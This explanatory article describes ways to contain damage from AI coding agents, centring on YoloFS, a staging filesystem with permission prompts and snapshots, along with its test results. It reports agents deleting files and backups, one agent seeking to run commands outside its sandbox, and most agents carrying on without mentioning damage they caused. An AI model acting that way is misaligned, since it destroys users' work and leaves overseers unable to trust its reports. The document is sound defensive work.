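The cheapest way to prepare for a bad deletion is to record a commit in Git before the agent starts. Dana can then return any file in that commit to its earlier state. Zhong and colleagues list what this leaves out:

- Git doesn't record changes until someone commits them, and uncommitted work is a common partial loss.
- It covers only chosen files inside the project. People often exclude large files and files with passwords, so Git has no copy of those to restore.
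- The history is in the .git folder, which an agent can delete or overwrite unless the sandbox protects it, as Codex's does.

A copy of the Git history on a server allows recovery if the agent damages the local history, as long as the agent has no credential that can rewrite that copy. Having Git track every file the agent can reach would be slow, because Git would have to scan all the folders for changes and store copies of the changed files.

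Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take snapshots. When a program changes a file after a snapshot, the filesystem writes the new data elsewhere and keeps the old data. Snapshots can include files that Git ignores. But restoring a whole snapshot undoes everyone's later changes, including those the agent didn't make. If Dana takes a snapshot at 9:00, writes notes at 9:30 and finds at 10:00 that the agent has ruined the build, returning everything to 9:00 also removes her notes. She can copy individual files out of the snapshot instead, if she knows which ones the agent changed. Her data also has to be on one of these filesystems already, or she has to move it to one.

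A backup is safe from the agent only if the agent cannot delete it. PocketOS had backups, but the same token could delete both the data and the backups. A backup drive plugged into Dana's laptop has the same weakness if her account can write to it. She can unplug the drive, use write-once storage, or send copies to a service using a credential that can add backups but not remove them.

Dana also needs to keep backups for longer than it might take to notice the damage. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 68% of the agents whose reaction was known carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed at once, but 10% noticed only later. If Dana keeps seven nightly backups and finds a damaged file after ten days, all seven contain the damaged version.

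### How YoloFS stages changes

The system can hold back an agent's changes until somebody has looked at them, instead of repairing the files afterwards. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can capture the writes from a single command, then apply them, discard them or keep them for inspection. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS holds back changes for a whole session.

YoloFS is a filesystem for Linux that sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary filesystem. The commands see all the usual files, but YoloFS stores their changes separately and keeps a map from each changed path to its current contents. Suppose the project has a folder named docs that contains draft.txt, plan.txt and a large video:

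| The agent's action | YoloFS's map afterwards | Original files |
|---|---|---|
| edits docs/draft.txt | docs/draft.txt points to a stored, edited copy | unchanged |
| deletes docs/plan.txt | docs/plan.txt also has an entry, which points to nothing | unchanged |
| renames docs to archive | archive points to the original docs folder, the two earlier entries move with it, and docs points to nothing | unchanged |

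The agent now sees a folder named archive with the edited draft and the video. Dana still sees docs as it was. At the end, she reviews a list of the differences. She can commit them to the real files, abort to discard them, or leave them for later. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

YoloFS handles renaming better than OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem that some developers already use to hold back agents' changes. When a program renames a file, YoloFS only changes the map, while OverlayFS normally copies the whole file, which takes a long time for a large video.

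### Going back one command

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command by default and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent notices a mistake, it can go back to an earlier snapshot without losing the rest of the session.

To make this possible, YoloFS records every change to the map in a journal and adds a marker at each snapshot. Suppose one command edits draft.txt, producing stored copy 1, and a second command edits it again after a snapshot. YoloFS keeps copy 1 unchanged and saves the new version as copy 2. To go back, it replays the journal up to the marker, which produces a map that points to copy 1. Copy 2 stays in the store, so the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake, and Dana can still see what happened.

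In YoloFS, ordinary file operations use only the current map, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. OverlayFS adds a layer for each snapshot, and it failed at about 50 layers in Zhong and colleagues' test. They also measured YoloFS's read and write speeds on one server and found them within 2% of the underlying filesystem's. In a test based on Linux kernel development, committing more than 100,000 files at the end added 3.5 seconds.

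### Permission requests during the work

Staging can't reverse the reading of a secret, so YoloFS checks sensitive accesses before they happen. Each path can have one of five policies:

- Allow permits everything that Dana's own permissions permit.
- Read-only permits reading and running files.
- Write-ask permits the same, but asks Dana before a write.
- Ask puts every access to her.
- Deny refuses all access.

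A rule for a folder applies to everything in it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When a command needs Dana's permission, YoloFS pauses it and shows her the path, the operation and the program's name. If she doesn't reply in time, YoloFS refuses the access. She can make her answer permanent, or change it later while the agent is running. Landlock can't relax a rule once it is in force.

Suppose the agent builds a project containing a hostile package whose build script tries to read Dana's SSH key. An ordinary approval prompt would show her a routine build command. YoloFS would let the build run and then prompt her to allow or deny the script's access to the key, a decision she is able to make.

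The agent must not be able to approve its own actions in the user's place. YoloFS serves as the root filesystem for the agent's commands, so they can reach files only through it. The kernel identifies processes running under YoloFS and blocks them from changing rules, granting permissions or committing changes. This works only if the harness sends every command through YoloFS. The harness does this with a hook, so the hook's settings need protection too.

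### What the tests of YoloFS found

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a supposed error-checking program also deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 projects. In the other three, including one where a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original, it accepted the damage as part of the task. The changes in those three projects were still only staged, so a user could have rejected them.

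Without YoloFS, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each failed in 10 of the 11 cases and asked the user in the remaining one. Gemini CLI failed in 9 and could not run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands. Codex then asked for permission to run them outside the sandbox but could not say what they would do. Neither Claude Code nor YoloFS gave the agent extra instructions to look for damage.

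The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to see. It could be harder to spot in a large project, where a command may change hundreds of files for good reasons. No real users took part, so the tests don't show how often people would catch the three changes that the agent accepted.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting a file, inside or outside the project. Both Claude Code rows in the table are for runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

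| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing its success rate. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where Claude Code interrupted the user 0.8 times per task without YoloFS and never with it. Codex interrupted the user as rarely as Claude Code with YoloFS because its sandbox also lets the agent write freely in the project, but the sandbox can't undo those writes.

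The test counted only the moments when the agent could not continue without the user. It left out the review at the end, which may be the larger job after a long session. If Dana commits without reading the changes, one large review has caused the same fatigue as many small prompts. The simulated user also allowed every request, so the test measured how often YoloFS prompts the user, not whether people make good decisions when prompted.

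Staging should also help with code that runs later. Dana's editor runs outside YoloFS, so it keeps using the original copy of Prettier until she commits the staged changes. The review also lists the altered copy, even though Git ignores it. But installing packages can change thousands of files, and she could easily miss one bad line.

### Effects that nobody can undo

| Effect | What can be restored | What remains |
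|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes or overwrites a local file | the file, from a staged original, snapshot or backup | work done since the last good copy |
| A password or key leaves the machine | nothing, but Dana can replace it with a new one | whatever someone did with it before then |
| A private document leaves the machine | nothing | somebody else has a copy |
| The agent deletes data on a remote service | the data, if the service has a backup that the agent's credential could not delete | changes since that backup, and the interruption |
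| Altered code runs outside the sandbox | the files it changed, if copies exist | anything it sent out or did through Dana's accounts |

If the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, those servers receive whatever the agent reads, so a secret can leave the laptop without the agent deliberately sending it anywhere. A note about the secret can also remain in the agent's memory files.

YoloFS doesn't control the network, and Zhong and colleagues treat other services as a separate problem. They suggest applying the same ideas to those services, and some could support this. A database can hold an agent's changes in a transaction until a person approves them, and a mail program can keep messages as drafts. Once a message is sent, however, the sender can only correct it with another message.
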